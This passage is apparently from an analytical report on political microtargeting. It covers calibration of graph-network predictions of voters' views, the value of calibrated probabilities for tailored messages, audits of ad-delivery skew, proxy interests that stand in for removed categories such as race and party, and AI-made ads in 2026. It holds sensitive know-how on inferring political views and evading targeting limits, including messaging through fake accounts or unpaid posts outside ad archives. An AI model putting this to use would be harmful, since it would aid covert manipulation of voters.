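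None of the standard corrections fixed this. For one network, temperature scaling reduced the overall ECE from 6.5% to 3.6%, but the error on confident predictions rose slightly, from 35.5% to 36.5%. The method applies the same temperature to every prediction, and the many near-guesses affect the choice of temperature more than the few confident predictions do. The figures for confident predictions are noisy because there were so few of them. Logistic regression, which did not use the friendships, had the same problem, so the cause is more likely to be the uninformative data than anything specific to graph networks.

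The supplement to the same paper reports a direct test on political views, whereas the Friendster result is sometimes relevant to politics only by analogy. The test covers 4,556 Facebook users at Purdue University in Indiana, joined by 23,325 friendships. The networks predicted which of two political views each user held from the user's religion, sex, number of friends and whether their home town was in Indiana, and from the same facts about their friends. With the two groups weighted equally, the predictions were right 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the weighting, they were right 66–71% of the time, little better than the figure of about 66% for always naming the larger group.

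The networks' ECE was about 4–7% before any correction, and temperature scaling sometimes lowered it and sometimes raised it. With 1,139 test people spread over about eight bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 3% by chance, so these networks were already fairly well calibrated. Their predictions lacked sharpness, which no choice of temperature could have provided.

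This dataset is old, comes from one university, and includes only students who had filled in the relevant parts of their profiles. It is also the only dataset in these tests that contains real political views. The others contain papers, products, web pages, road sensor readings and similar data, where labels are easy to collect and nobody has a reason to hide them.

### Where calibration breaks

Friends who influence one another are a problem even when average calibration is perfect, because a model can give the same percentage to someone with four independent friends and someone with four colleagues who always agree. A single temperature for everybody can correct the average of the two cases but not each case. Tae and colleagues proved a version of this: if people with the same raw scores need different temperatures because their neighbourhoods differ, any correction based on the scores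 alone leaves some error. However, HoTS measures whether neighbours share a class, not whether they reached their opinions separately.

Labels from volunteers cause a different error. Suppose half of the people who state their politics online support A, and the model is calibrated on them. A score of 70% then means the evidence is 2.33 times as likely for a supporter of A as for an opponent. If only 30% of the electorate supports A, the same evidence gives a probability of 50%. The model will be overconfident when it predicts support for A across the whole electorate, and testing it on volunteers will not reveal the error.

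Teixeira and colleagues found that this effect was large on Friendster, where about two-thirds of the labelled users were single. For their most accurate network, ECE was 4.4% when they weighted the four answers equally, as in training, and 11.0% when they used the real mix. Temperature scaling lowered the first figure by about 0.1 percentage points and the second by less. A campaign can correct for the mix if it knows the true shares from polls. It is harder to correct for volunteers being more partisan than other people, or having friends who agree with them more, as is likely for donors like those in Barberá's study.

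Opinions also move during a campaign. Bahi worked out what this does to a simple graph network that averages over a person's neighbours. If the network's stated log-odds are $t$, the true log-odds are $\kappa t$, where

$$\kappa = \frac{(2h_t - 1)\,\bigl(1 + 4h_s(1-h_s)\rho\bigr)}{(2h_s - 1)\,\bigl(1 + 4h_t(1-h_t)\rho\bigr)}$$

Here $h_s$ is the share of ties that joined people on the same side when the modeller calibrated the network, and $h_t$ is the share now. $\rho$ measures how clearly people's own features separate the two sides, relative to the noise. The term $2h - 1$ appears because friends on the same side add to the signal and friends on the other side cancel it, so no signal is left at $h = 0.5$.

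Suppose $\rho$ is 1 and the share falls from 80% to 60% because many people have changed sides and their friends have not. Then $\kappa$ is 0.28, and predictions with a stated confidence of 90% are right only 65% of the time. If friends become more alike, $\kappa$ rises above 1 and the predictions become under-confident. Noisier features, which can result from users posting less about themselves, always push towards over-confidence. The formula assumes two groups of equal size and people with many ties, so the exact numbers won't carry over to an electorate.

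ECE can fall because a model has become less accurate. When Huang and colleagues rewired the ties of Cora at random, the uncorrected model's ECE fell from 13.5% to 7.2% because its accuracy dropped to near its low confidence.

Bahi's repair is to fit a new temperature, which works if there are new labels. On each of five real graphs with artificially noisier features, fitting one temperature to new labels reduced the ECE to 2.4% or less. Without new labels, the method has to estimate the network's current accuracy from the network's own outputs, and these estimates were unreliable. On a graph of Amazon ratings, it estimated an accuracy of 81% when the true accuracy was 38%, and the resulting correction raised the ECE from 8.5% to 43.2%. A campaign would have to get new labels by surveying people who resemble the electorate, and faster computation doesn't reduce the cost of those surveys.

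## What a better-calibrated prediction is worth to a campaign

A prediction is worth nothing to a campaign unless it changes what the campaign does. Suppose a campaign sends every voter a generic leaflet and is thinking of replacing some copies with one written for religious voters. If the tailored leaflet fits the recipient, it does better than the generic one by an amount $b$. If it doesn't fit, it does worse by $c$. With a probability $p$ of a fit, the expected gain from tailoring is

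$$pb - (1-p)c = (b+c)\left(p - \frac{c}{b+c}\right)$$

so the campaign should send the tailored leaflet only when $p$ is above $c/(b+c)$. If a wrong guess costs as much as a right one gains, the threshold is 50%. If it costs nine times as much, the threshold is 90%. Any extra cost $d$ of producing the tailored version, in the same units, raises the threshold to $(c+d)/(b+c)$, so cheap generated text makes tailoring worthwhile at lower probabilities.

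A model of the social graph can help estimate $p$, but $b$ and $c$ are effects of messages and have to be measured in experiments.

### Four models, one threshold

In an example with $b = 2$ and $c = 3$, the threshold is 60%. The campaign has 100,000 voters, and the true probability of a fit is 90% for half of them and 50% for the rest. Tailoring gains an average of 1.5 units per person in the 90% group and loses an average of 0.5 per person in the 50% group.

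| Model | Prediction for the 90% group | Prediction for the 50% group | Who gets the tailored leaflet | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated and sharp | 90% | 50% | The 90% group | 75,000 |
| Over-confident | 97% | 65% | Everyone | 50,000 |
| Calibrated but not sharp | 70% | 70% | Everyone | 50,000 |
| Under-confident | 58% | 50% | Nobody | 0 |

The under-confident model does worst here, and graph neural networks often err in that direction.

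*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the general formula for a doctor deciding whether to intervene. With calibrated probabilities, the value of the decision is the average of $p - t$ over all cases, where $p$ is the probability, $t$ is the threshold, and cases below the threshold count as zero. Multiplying by $b + c$ converts this value to the campaign's units. In the example, $b + c$ is 5 and half the voters are 0.3 above the threshold, so the value is 5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 per person, or 75,000 in total.

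The over-confident model and the one that gives everyone 70% both lose 25,000 units, but only the over-confident one is easy to fix. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) separate these two kinds of loss in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*. They proved that the best way to make decisions from a model's scores alone is to recalibrate them and then apply the ordinary threshold. If higher scores always go with higher true probabilities, moving the threshold instead works just as well. For the over-confident model, any threshold between 65% and 97% recovers the full 75,000. Neither fix helps the model that gives everyone 70%, because it gives two different groups the same score and needs new information to separate them. They call this grouping loss.

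Recalibration also requires only a small survey. Suppose the campaign surveys 400 of the people with a score of 65% and finds that the leaflet fits 200 of them. The estimate is 50% with a standard error of 2.5 points, which is far enough below 60% to rule out the leaflet for all 50,000 people in the group.

The size of the calibration error doesn't reliably indicate the size of the loss. The over-confident model has an ECE of 11%. A model that gave the two groups 68% and 50% would have the same ECE but cause no loss, because its errors don't move anyone across the threshold. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that ECE limits how much a decision-maker can lose by trusting the probabilities, but only loosely.

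The rule also does not depend on where the doubt comes from. If a newcomer and someone with 20 friends on each side both have a 50% chance of a fit, the expected gain from tailoring is the same. A separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty therefore does not improve a single decision about whether to send a message.

### When only the order matters

Many campaigns have money to contact a certain number of people, so they work down from the top of a ranked list rather than applying a threshold. Calibration then doesn't matter as long as the order is right, and temperature scaling would produce the same list.

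*Political Campaigns and Big Data* gives a hypothetical example with 8.5 million voters, about the size of Florida's electorate. In it, campaign contact raises support by two percentage points on average, and a score ranks voters by how strongly they respond.

| Voters, by score | Effect of contact | Votes gained | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | +6 points | 102,000 | 102,000 |
| Second fifth | +4 points | 68,000 | 170,000 |
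| Middle fifth | +2 points | 34,000 | 204,000 |
| Fourth fifth | none | 0 | 204,000 |
| Bottom fifth | −2 points | −34,000 | 170,000 |

A campaign that can afford to contact a fifth of the voters gains 102,000 votes if it chooses them by score, compared with 34,000 if it chooses them at random. It only needs to know who is in the top fifth. A campaign that could contact everyone needs to know where on the list the effect reaches zero, because contacting the people past that point loses it 34,000 votes. Calibration therefore matters more to a campaign with a large budget, or with very cheap messages, than to one that runs out of money near the top of the list.

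A ranking can also be too weak to help. *The Impact of Technologies in Political Campaigns* (Hoferer, Böttcher and colleagues, 2019) models activists who visit a persuadable voter and also try to win over that voter's neighbours on the network. The activists' targeting technology guarantees that at least a certain share of the people in each place they visit currently favour the rival. When the candidates have equal support, about half the people reached by a random visit already favour the rival, so a guarantee of 30% adds almost nothing. Targeting gave an advantage only once the guarantee reached about 50%, and the transition was sharper when voters had more neighbours.

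### The penalty for a wrong guess

If a tailored message doesn't hurt the campaign among people it doesn't fit, $c$ and the threshold are both zero, and the campaign can tailor without considering probabilities. The value of calibration therefore depends on whether mistargeted people punish the sender.

Hersh and Schaffner (2011), in *When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, tested this in a survey of 2,500 Americans in October 2010. Respondents read about an invented congressional candidate named Williams. The survey randomly varied his party and the group he promised to work hard for: the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. Respondents rated how likely they were to vote for him, from 0 to 100. About a third answered "not sure", and Hersh and Schaffner excluded them from the analysis.

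Adding up the coefficients in their regression gives the effect of each narrow promise compared with the promise to the middle class. These effects determine a threshold. Born-again Christians stand in for religious conservatives.

| Candidate and promise | Effect on the group | Effect on everyone else | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, religious conservatives | +23 | −30 | 57% |
| Republican, Latinos | +18 | −22 | 56% |
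| Democrat, unions | +6 | −18 | 74% |
| Democrat, Latinos | 0 | −19 | Nearly 100% |
| Republican, unions | −13 | −22 | Never send |
| Democrat, religious conservatives | −10 | −36 | Never send |

Only the 23-point gain among born-again Christians is statistically clear. Latinos and union members each made up about 7% of the sample, so the estimates for them are rough.

The Republican's promise to religious conservatives benefits most from prediction. About 32% of the sample were born-again Christians, so sending the promise to everyone would lower the average rating by about 13 points. Sending it to a list that is 75% born-again would raise the average rating on that list by about 9 points. The Democrat's promise to Latinos would not raise the average rating even on a list made up only of Latinos.

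In *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (2013), Hersh and Schaffner concluded from their experiments that voters rarely prefer targeted promises, and that mistargeted voters penalize candidates enough to cancel the gains. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note*, non-Latinos who saw the message aimed at Latinos rated the candidate about 25 points lower. Hersh estimated that 25% of the people whom campaigns target as Latino don't identify that way. When Hersh, who is married and Jewish, looked himself up in a campaign database, it listed him as an unmarried Protestant.

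These penalties are probably larger than a real campaign would face. The respondents knew only the candidate's party and one promise, so the promise had an unusually large influence. A lower rating also doesn't always mean a lost vote.

However, other studies found the same pattern. Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, reviews an experiment in which Spanish-language advertisements won support among bilingual voters and lost it among people who spoke only English. In another, white Democrats became less supportive of their party when they learned of its outreach to Latinos. A better prediction wouldn't have prevented that, because the problem arose when other people learned of the message. Druckman also notes that the risk is lower when a campaign picks the message that works best for a person's profile and the message names no group. Calibration is worth less for such messages.

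Two experiments on charity appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured both $b$ and $c$ with very small amounts of real money. Each participant received $0.10 to keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each charity had a short social media post, written either by a person or by a language model. Two posts were generic, two fitted the participant's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and two were written for someone with the opposite profile. An older, right-leaning religious man would see posts meant for a young, left-leaning woman with no religion.

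In Study 1 (658 participants), correct personalisation brought no significant gain over generic posts, while false personalisation reduced donations. In Study 2 (642 participants), personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus, generic posts 11.1% and falsely personalised posts 11.0%. Taken at face value, the Study 2 results give a gain of 2.6 percentage points and a penalty of 0.1, so the threshold would be about 4% and nearly any guess would be worth acting on. If the true gain in Study 1 was zero, the threshold there would be 100% and tailoring would never increase donations. Two similar experiments by the same researchers therefore lead to almost opposite decisions, and a campaign that didn't know which result applied to its own message would gain little from knowing $p$ precisely.

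The penalty was more consistent in how participants rated the posts. In both studies, they rated the language model's falsely personalised posts as less persuasive than its generic ones, but showed no such difference for posts written by people. The false profiles were wrong on politics, religion and sex all at once, whereas a real model would usually get some of these right.

The penalty for a wrong prediction is easier to work out for messages that encourage people to vote. A reminder that brings out an opponent hurts a campaign as much as one that brings out a supporter helps it, so the threshold is a 50% chance that the recipient is a supporter. Slate (2012) describes a get-out-the-vote letter from the conservative organiser Ralph Reed that went to a married Catholic mother in the suburbs of Richmond, Virginia, who was volunteering to make phone calls for Barack Obama. She regularly voted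 in Democratic primaries, and that public record was a better guide to her politics than her religion or the value of her house.

### The cost of a vote

The savings from a better or cheaper prediction depend on the campaign's other costs. Suppose an advertisement costs $0.10 per person reached and raises support among those people by 0.1 percentage points. The campaign then wins one vote for every 1,000 people it reaches, at a cost of $100. If better targeting raises the effect by a fifth, to 0.12 points, a vote costs about $83.

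Suppose that scoring each person costs $0.001, and a faster model cuts this to $0.0001. The total cost per person falls from $0.101 to $0.1001, a saving of 0.9%. For a campaign that reaches 10 million people, the cheaper model saves $9,000, enough to win about 90 more votes, while the improvement in targeting is worth about 2,000 votes.

An improvement of a fifth is plausible but optimistic. Suppose the campaign in the Florida example reaches only half of the people it tries to contact. It would win 85,000 votes by trying everyone and 102,000, a fifth more, by leaving out the people it gains nothing by contacting. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* treats these assumptions as generous and the result as an upper bound. The extra 17,000 votes are 0.2% of the total vote but 23% of Obama's winning margin in Florida in 2012.

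*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) also estimated a cost of $100 per vote for video advertisements, based on a price of $50 per 1,000 views and an effect of 0.05 percentage points. The effect is by far the weakest part of such estimates. The researchers assumed that an advertisement's effect in real life is 1% of its effect in a survey experiment, which was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked. The median answer was 14%, which would put the cost of a vote at about $7.

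In the same study, advertisements on Meta's platforms invited people to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68. Nearly all of that was spent on getting people to start the conversation, and only about $0.05 on running the language model.

Cheap prediction matters when delivering a message costs almost nothing. In the table, the effect stays at 0.1 points and only the campaign's cost per person reached changes.

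| Delivery cost per person | Cost per vote, scoring at $0.001 | Cost per vote, scoring at $0.0001 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $101.00 | $100.10 | 0.9% |
| $0.01 | $11.00 | $10.10 | 8% |
| $0.001 | $2.00 | $1.10 | 45% |
| Nothing | $1.00 | $0.10 | 90% |

The bottom rows could describe an email list that a campaign already owns, or posts from fake accounts. These rows are probably too favourable, because people can easily ignore a free message and its effect may be well below 0.1 points. With paid advertising, the platform already predicts who will respond, so a campaign's own scores may add less.

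Calibration is also more valuable when messages are free to send. A campaign that pays for each contact usually runs out of money before it reaches people whom the message would put off. If contact is free, the only reason to leave someone out is the risk of putting them off, so the campaign needs to know when that risk outweighs the chance of persuading them.

### Whom to survey

A campaign can also use uncertainty to decide whom to ask about their views. A survey that reveals for certain whether the tailored leaflet fits someone is worth $(1-p)c$ when $p$ is above the threshold, because it can prevent a bad message, and $pb$ when $p$ is below it, because it can find a good one. With $b = 2$ and $c = 3$, the answer is worth 0.3 units for someone at 90%, 1.0 for someone at 50% and 1.2 for someone at 60%. The best people to ask are those nearest the threshold, not necessarily those with the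 most uncertain predictions. Slate makes the similar point that data is worth much less when it only confirms what a campaign already believed about its targets.

A campaign can't afford to survey everyone, so the answers it gets also have to improve its predictions for people it doesn't ask. Epistemic uncertainty helps it choose whom to ask. Suppose the model gives everyone in two groups of 10,000 people a 50% chance that the tailored leaflet fits them. For the first group, it has plenty of evidence that the leaflet fits about half. The second group consists of newcomers, and the leaflet is equally likely to fit 20% or 80% of them. Asking 30 people in the first group would change nothing, but asking 30 newcomers would almost certainly show which share is right. If it is 80%, the campaign sends the tailored leaflet to all the newcomers and gains 10,000 units. If it is 20%, the campaign sends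 them the generic leaflet as before. On average, the 30 answers are worth 5,000 units.

Telling these two groups apart is probably the most useful thing an uncertainty model adds, because the campaign then has to pay for fewer surveys.

According to Harvard's *The Business of Predicting and Winning Elections*, analytics companies send thousands of surveys a week to people on the voter file. The surveys ask about turnout and candidate choice, and include a randomised test of whether hearing a candidate's position changes anyone's support. The companies use the answers to score the rest of the file. Some campaigns skip the scoring and use only the survey answers, so they don't need to predict anyone's opinion. Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe a pro-choice group in Oregon that surveyed voters in 2008 and sent those who said they were pro-choice a letter explaining that their senator was not,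 and the letter changed votes.

### Which advertisement to test next

Campaigns are also unsure which of their advertisements work best. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that 51 American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people through a company called Swayable. The advertisements' true effects typically differed from the average effect by about half the average. Features such as a negative tone or an appeal to anger didn't reliably predict which advertisements worked, and what succeeded in one election often failed in another.

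The advertisement most worth retesting is one that could still be the best. Suppose advertisement A has an estimated effect of 3 points with a standard error of 0.5, B has 2.5 with a standard error of 1.5, and C has 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5. B has roughly a 38% chance of being better than A, and C has almost none. The campaign should therefore test B next, even though A has the higher estimate.

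Hewitt and colleagues simulated how much a campaign should spend on testing, assuming $15,000 to produce an advertisement, $2.50 for each test subject and $200 of television advertising per vote. For media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million, the best share to spend on experiments was about 10–13%. With a budget of $1 million, a campaign could make five advertisements and test them on 10,000 people for $100,000. If it could always identify the best of the five, its advertising would be about 59% more effective than average, which would easily repay the cost. The actual gain is smaller because campaigns sometimes choose the wrong advertisement based on test results.

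Testing of this kind is already common. Swayable's *Six insights for building winning campaigns in 2026* reports that the company ran tests for most congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. Testing helps rich campaigns most, because they can show the winning advertisement to more people. The uncertainty in the results depends on the size of each experiment, so a better model of the social graph would do little to reduce it.

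## How advertising platforms choose who sees a political advertisement

A campaign on Facebook or Google uses its model of the electorate to choose an audience. Predictions from the platform's own model then determine who in that audience sees the advertisement and what each view costs.

### From audience to auction

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, describe how this works on Facebook. In outline, there are four steps:

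1. The advertiser sets an audience, a budget and an objective. The audience can be a description, such as people near a certain town with a certain interest, or an uploaded list of names, email addresses or phone numbers, which Facebook matches to its users. The objective can be "Reach", for as many people as possible, or "Traffic", for people likely to click.
2. When a user opens a page with space for an advertisement, the platform finds the advertisements whose audience includes that user. For each one, it predicts how likely the user is to respond.
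3. An auction combines each prediction with a bid. Advertisers often set only a budget and let Facebook bid for them.
4. The winning advertisement appears and the platform charges for it. Few budgets cover the whole audience, so these auctions pick out a part of it.

In simple form, the auction ranks advertisements by

$$\text{score} = \text{bid} \times P(\text{response}) + \text{quality}$$

where the quality term reflects things like how often people hide the advertisement. Facebook tells advertisers that a relevant advertisement can therefore beat one with a higher bid.

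Unlike a campaign working down a ranked list, a platform needs calibrated probabilities because it multiplies them by bids. Suppose three advertisers with advertisements of equal quality want the same space. A bids $2 per click and has a 1% chance of a click, so showing its advertisement is worth 2 cents on average. B bids $1 per click and has a 3% chance, which is worth 3 cents. C pays 2.5 cents per view, whether or not anybody clicks. B should win. But if the model halves every click probability, it values A at 1 cent and B at 1.5 cents, so C wins. The model still ranks B above A, but the platform earns half a cent less on average.

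In *Ad Click Prediction*, McMahan, Holt and colleagues at Google (2013) describe a system for predicting clicks on search advertisements. They call accurate and well-calibrated predictions essential to running the auction for these advertisements. The system made many billions of predictions a day. A separate step compared predicted with actual click rates on different slices of the data, then adjusted the predictions with a curve that kept them in the same order.

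The auction makes calibration harder. If ten advertisements are equally good and the model's errors are random, the winner will usually be one that the model overrates. McMahan and Muralidharan (2012), in *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms*, also point out that correcting the predictions changes which advertisements win, and so changes the data for the next correction.

Google's engineers also had a way to measure the uncertainty of their model's predictions. A platform sometimes has to show an advertisement it knows little about to learn how people respond, so it needs to know which predictions rest on little data. The model already kept a running total for each feature, such as a word in the advertisement, that grew as it was trained on more examples. McMahan and colleagues turned these totals into an uncertainty score that takes about as much computation as the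 prediction itself. In their tests, the score performed about as well as training 32 models on random parts of the data. The tests used simulated clicks and did not measure effects on voting. Still, at least one advertising company was working on uncertainty estimates that needed little computation, at enormous scale, years before the graph methods that prompted the warnings about elections.

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a system for more than 750 million daily users and a million advertisers, and uses calibration as one of its two main measures of success. The system combined decision trees with logistic regression and did over 3% better than either alone. The most useful inputs were records of the user's past behavior and the advertisement's past performance, which outside researchers don't have.

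### What audits of delivery found

Under the ranking rule, a campaign should have to pay more to reach people who are unlikely to respond to its advertisement. To beat a rival with a score of 1 cent, it must bid more than 50 cents per response if the predicted response rate is 2%, and more than $1 if the rate is 1%.

Ali and colleagues tested whether this happens along party lines by spending about $13,700 on political advertisements in 2019. Most were copies of real ones, and the candidates they compared were Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. Facebook reports where people saw an advertisement but not their politics, so the researchers used location to infer party. They used North Carolina's voter records to upload a list of Democrats who lived in one set of media markets and Republicans who lived in the others. They could then count a view in Charlotte as a Democrat's and one in Raleigh as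 a Republican's. They repeated the test with the parties swapped.

The advertisements had the same audience, budget and timing. Democrats made up over 65% of the people who saw the Democratic advertisements, under 40% of those who saw the Republican ones and 47% of those who saw neutral ones that encouraged people to vote. This test used the Traffic objective, so the researchers had asked for some of the skew. But skew also appeared under the Reach objective, with audiences built from Facebook's guesses about who was liberal or conservative. There, liberals made up over 60% of the people who saw the Democratic advertisements and 25% of those who saw the Republican ones.

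The price also differed. For a conservative audience, 1,000 views cost $15.39 for the Sanders advertisement and $10.98 for the Trump one. On the first day, the Sanders advertisement reached 4,772 people and the Trump one reached 7,588. The pattern was reversed for liberal audiences, while a neutral advertisement cost about the same for both groups.

Another experiment separated the effect of Facebook's predictions from the effect of users' reactions. The researchers ran three advertisements that looked identical, with an American flag and a call to register to vote. When Facebook automatically scanned the page behind each link, the researchers' server sent it a copy of Trump's site, Sanders's site or a neutral page. Users who clicked always reached the same voting information site. Delivery and price were still skewed, so Facebook must have based its decisions at least partly on the content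 of the linked page.

These results come from a few advertisements for two candidates, and Facebook has since changed its system. The skew also didn't appear when the audience was made up of donors to the candidates, which surprised the researchers.

Evidence from real campaigns is broader but less controlled. Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*, analysed 81,549 advertisements from the 2021 German federal election. The advertisements cost €9.8 million and received 1.1 billion views. The study compared the age and gender of the audience each party targeted with those of the audience it reached. The two age distributions differed by 4.6 to 6.4 years on average, depending on the party. The far-right AfD reached 12.9% more men than it had targeted, while the Greens reached 5% more women and 8% fewer men. Both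 differences match the gender balance of the parties' existing supporters.

The AfD averaged 203 views per euro and the Greens 36. Bär and colleagues interpret this as the algorithm favouring populists, but the parties also ran different advertisements for different audiences, and the pro-business FDP did almost as well as the AfD, with 182. The researchers used regressions to try to account for some of these differences, but they couldn't hold the audience fixed and change only the content, as Ali and colleagues did. Their regressions also suggest that narrow targeting reduces views per euro. Adding about 18 exclusion criteria was associated with 68 fewer views per euro, against an average of 127.

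These price differences can outweigh the benefit of a better model. Suppose a campaign uses its model to find people on whom an advertisement has 20% more effect, but the platform rates them a poor match and charges 40% more to reach them, which is the gap between the Sanders and Trump prices. The campaign would then win about 14% fewer votes per dollar than before.

### Proxies for categories that platforms have removed

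In January 2022, Facebook removed many targeting options related to political affiliation, religion, race, health and sexual orientation. In *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*, Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) examined how advertisers chose audiences after this change, using data on more than 22,000 accounts that ran political advertisements in the five weeks before the 2022 US midterms. These accounts used over 19,000 different interests, behaviours and demographic traits to target their advertisements.

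To find out which interests could stand in for party or race, the researchers uploaded lists of people from a single party or racial group and checked how common each interest was on each list. A second method started from the Facebook pages popular with people who had a given interest and used an outside rating of websites' political slant. The two methods gave largely similar results. Advertisers on both sides had spent millions of dollars on ads that used interests with a strong political or racial skew to include or exclude people.

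An interest label can help advertisers reach a group even when the people in it don't have that interest. Facebook listed many Black users as interested in the 1985 film *The Breakfast Club*, probably because it confused the film with a radio show of the same name. The label was still an effective way to select Black users.

An advertiser who spends on a skewed interest isn't necessarily trying to get around the rules, since a message about hunting would naturally go to hunters. But the study shows that advertisers can still make the same selection by other means after a category is removed by name. The researchers found the proxies without a new model, using Facebook's own advertising tools and public data, and paid Facebook nothing.

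### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, most limits on political targeting come from the platforms. The proposed Honest Ads Act would have made them publish targeting information for every advertisement in their public archives, but Congress never passed it. The platforms' policies differ widely, as Sapiezynski and colleagues describe. TikTok bans political advertising. Google allows political advertisers to target by location, age and gender, but not by interests or uploaded lists. Facebook removed more sensitive categories in March 2024 but has not limited political advertisers to a short list of permitted criteria. Twitter banned political advertising in 2019 but allowed it again after becoming X. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks election advertising, includes X in its 2026 digital spending figures, along with Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram),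 Google and Snapchat.

Limits on the advertiser's choices don't apply to the delivery algorithm. Ali and colleagues warn that such limits can even increase the algorithm's influence, because a broader audience gives the platform more people to choose from.

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, covers both the targeting and the delivery of online political advertising. A company may use personal data for either purpose only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person gave explicit, separate consent to this use. Even with consent, it may not profile people using sensitive data such as political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. The regulation does not ban microtargeting completely, and it does not cover political opinions that people express in a personal capacity.

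Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop political advertising in the EU before the regulation took full effect, and Meta announced the same in July 2025. Both cited legal uncertainty and the difficulty of complying, and both stopped running these advertisements in autumn 2025. A German party can no longer buy the kind of advertisement that Bär and colleagues studied, whether targeted or not.

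### Renting a model or building one

When a platform sells political advertising, the campaign also gets the use of the platform's model of its users. Sapiezynski and colleagues describe how Facebook took over data analysis that campaigns once had to do themselves, using people's activity on and off the platform. Ali and colleagues think Facebook probably also uses people's friends to infer their politics. An academic graph network trained on public follows has much less data, so for a campaign that already advertises on Facebook, it would often be a weaker version of what the ad price includes.

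A published method is most useful to people who cannot use the platform's model or choose not to. These include political parties in the EU since the withdrawal, groups that want to stay out of public advertising archives, and anyone who spreads messages through ordinary posts instead of paid ones. They have to make their own predictions, and an open method with published code saves them much of that work.

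Campaigns may keep more choice than this argument suggests. On Facebook, they can upload a list of voters of their choosing. The platform matches the list to accounts by email address and phone number, which takes no graph model, but a model can help campaigns choose the names. The delivery algorithm still selects from the list, as it did with the voter lists that Ali and colleagues uploaded, but they found the strongest skew with small budgets. If a campaign has a short list and enough money to reach nearly everyone on it, the algorithm has little effect on who sees the advertisement, and the quality of the campaign's own model matters a great deal.

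Letters, phone calls and doorstep visits involve no delivery algorithm, so a campaign can use its own scores to choose who gets them. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republican campaigns use AI to predict how voters may respond to advertisements, and a platform called MiroFish to forecast opinion with simulated people. This is evidence that campaigns want their own tools, but not that the tools are accurate. In the experiment by Proma and colleagues, the opinions of simulated people only weakly matched those of the real people.

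### AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterms, according to a report by the journalism institute Poynter (Deck, 2026). That is more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 elections, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements. This is the most widely reported figure about AI in the midterms, but it concerns how campaigns made their advertisements, not how they chose who would see them.

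Spending rose quickly during the year. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 33 advertisements made at least partly with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September, it had found 164, with just under $80 million spent. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that the count reached 220 by 11 October and that spending in 2024 was less than $50,000.

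The Wesleyan Media Project identifies political advertisements that use AI-generated material by looking for AI disclaimers, following news reports and watching for AI-made images (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). It then uses estimates of what sponsors spent on each advertisement. The count covers broadcast television, streaming and digital platforms. If an advertisement contains one AI-generated handshake, all spending on it is counted, even if it runs on television across a whole state. The totals therefore don't measure the cost of using AI or the extent of microtargeting.

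These counts are also probably too low, because AI can be hard to spot and federal law neither regulates its use in political advertising nor requires a disclaimer (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*). More than 70% of the advertisements counted by October had no disclaimer.

Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) puts spending on all advertising for the election cycle at more than $7 billion by late October, so the $187 million spent on identified AI advertisements is less than 3% of the total. Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas did not need to predict anything about individual voters to make one of these advertisements, which showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender.

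## How far advertisements and tailored messages change votes

Reaching the right person matters only if the message affects them. Researchers have measured that effect in surveys, in live campaigns and by removing advertisements. The estimates tend to be smaller when the test is closer to ordinary life.

### Advertising in general

Hewitt and colleagues analysed campaign tests in which surveys showed some people an advertisement and immediately afterwards asked everyone how they would vote. The average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in races for lower offices in 2018, 1.2 points in such races in 2020, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Advertisements probably had less effect in the presidential race because people already knew a great deal about Donald Trump and Joe Biden.

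Some advertisements worked better than others, and a presidential advertisement one standard deviation better than average would have moved vote choice by about 1.1 points. Intuition is a poor guide to which advertisements work better. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that young, highly political campaign staff mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters.

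The archive includes every test, so campaigns couldn't hide the failures. But the clients were all Democratic or left-leaning groups, and the surveys measured opinions within minutes of people seeing the ads. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in the field.

Field experiments have the opposite problem, because they often add only a few advertisements to the hundreds that voters see anyway. One pollster compared this to testing the health effects of a single potato chip. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues quote that criticism in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (2023) and respond by testing an entire campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months of 2020 on social media advertisements against Trump and for Biden in five battleground states. The study compares 1.7 million voters in the treatment group, who saw an average of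 754 advertisements each, with a control group of 288,000 whom Acronym excluded from the campaign at random.

Acronym chose these people using the kind of scores that campaigns buy. It required a Trump support score between 30 and 70 and a turnout score between 20 and 80, and from July it also required a low score for political attention or education.

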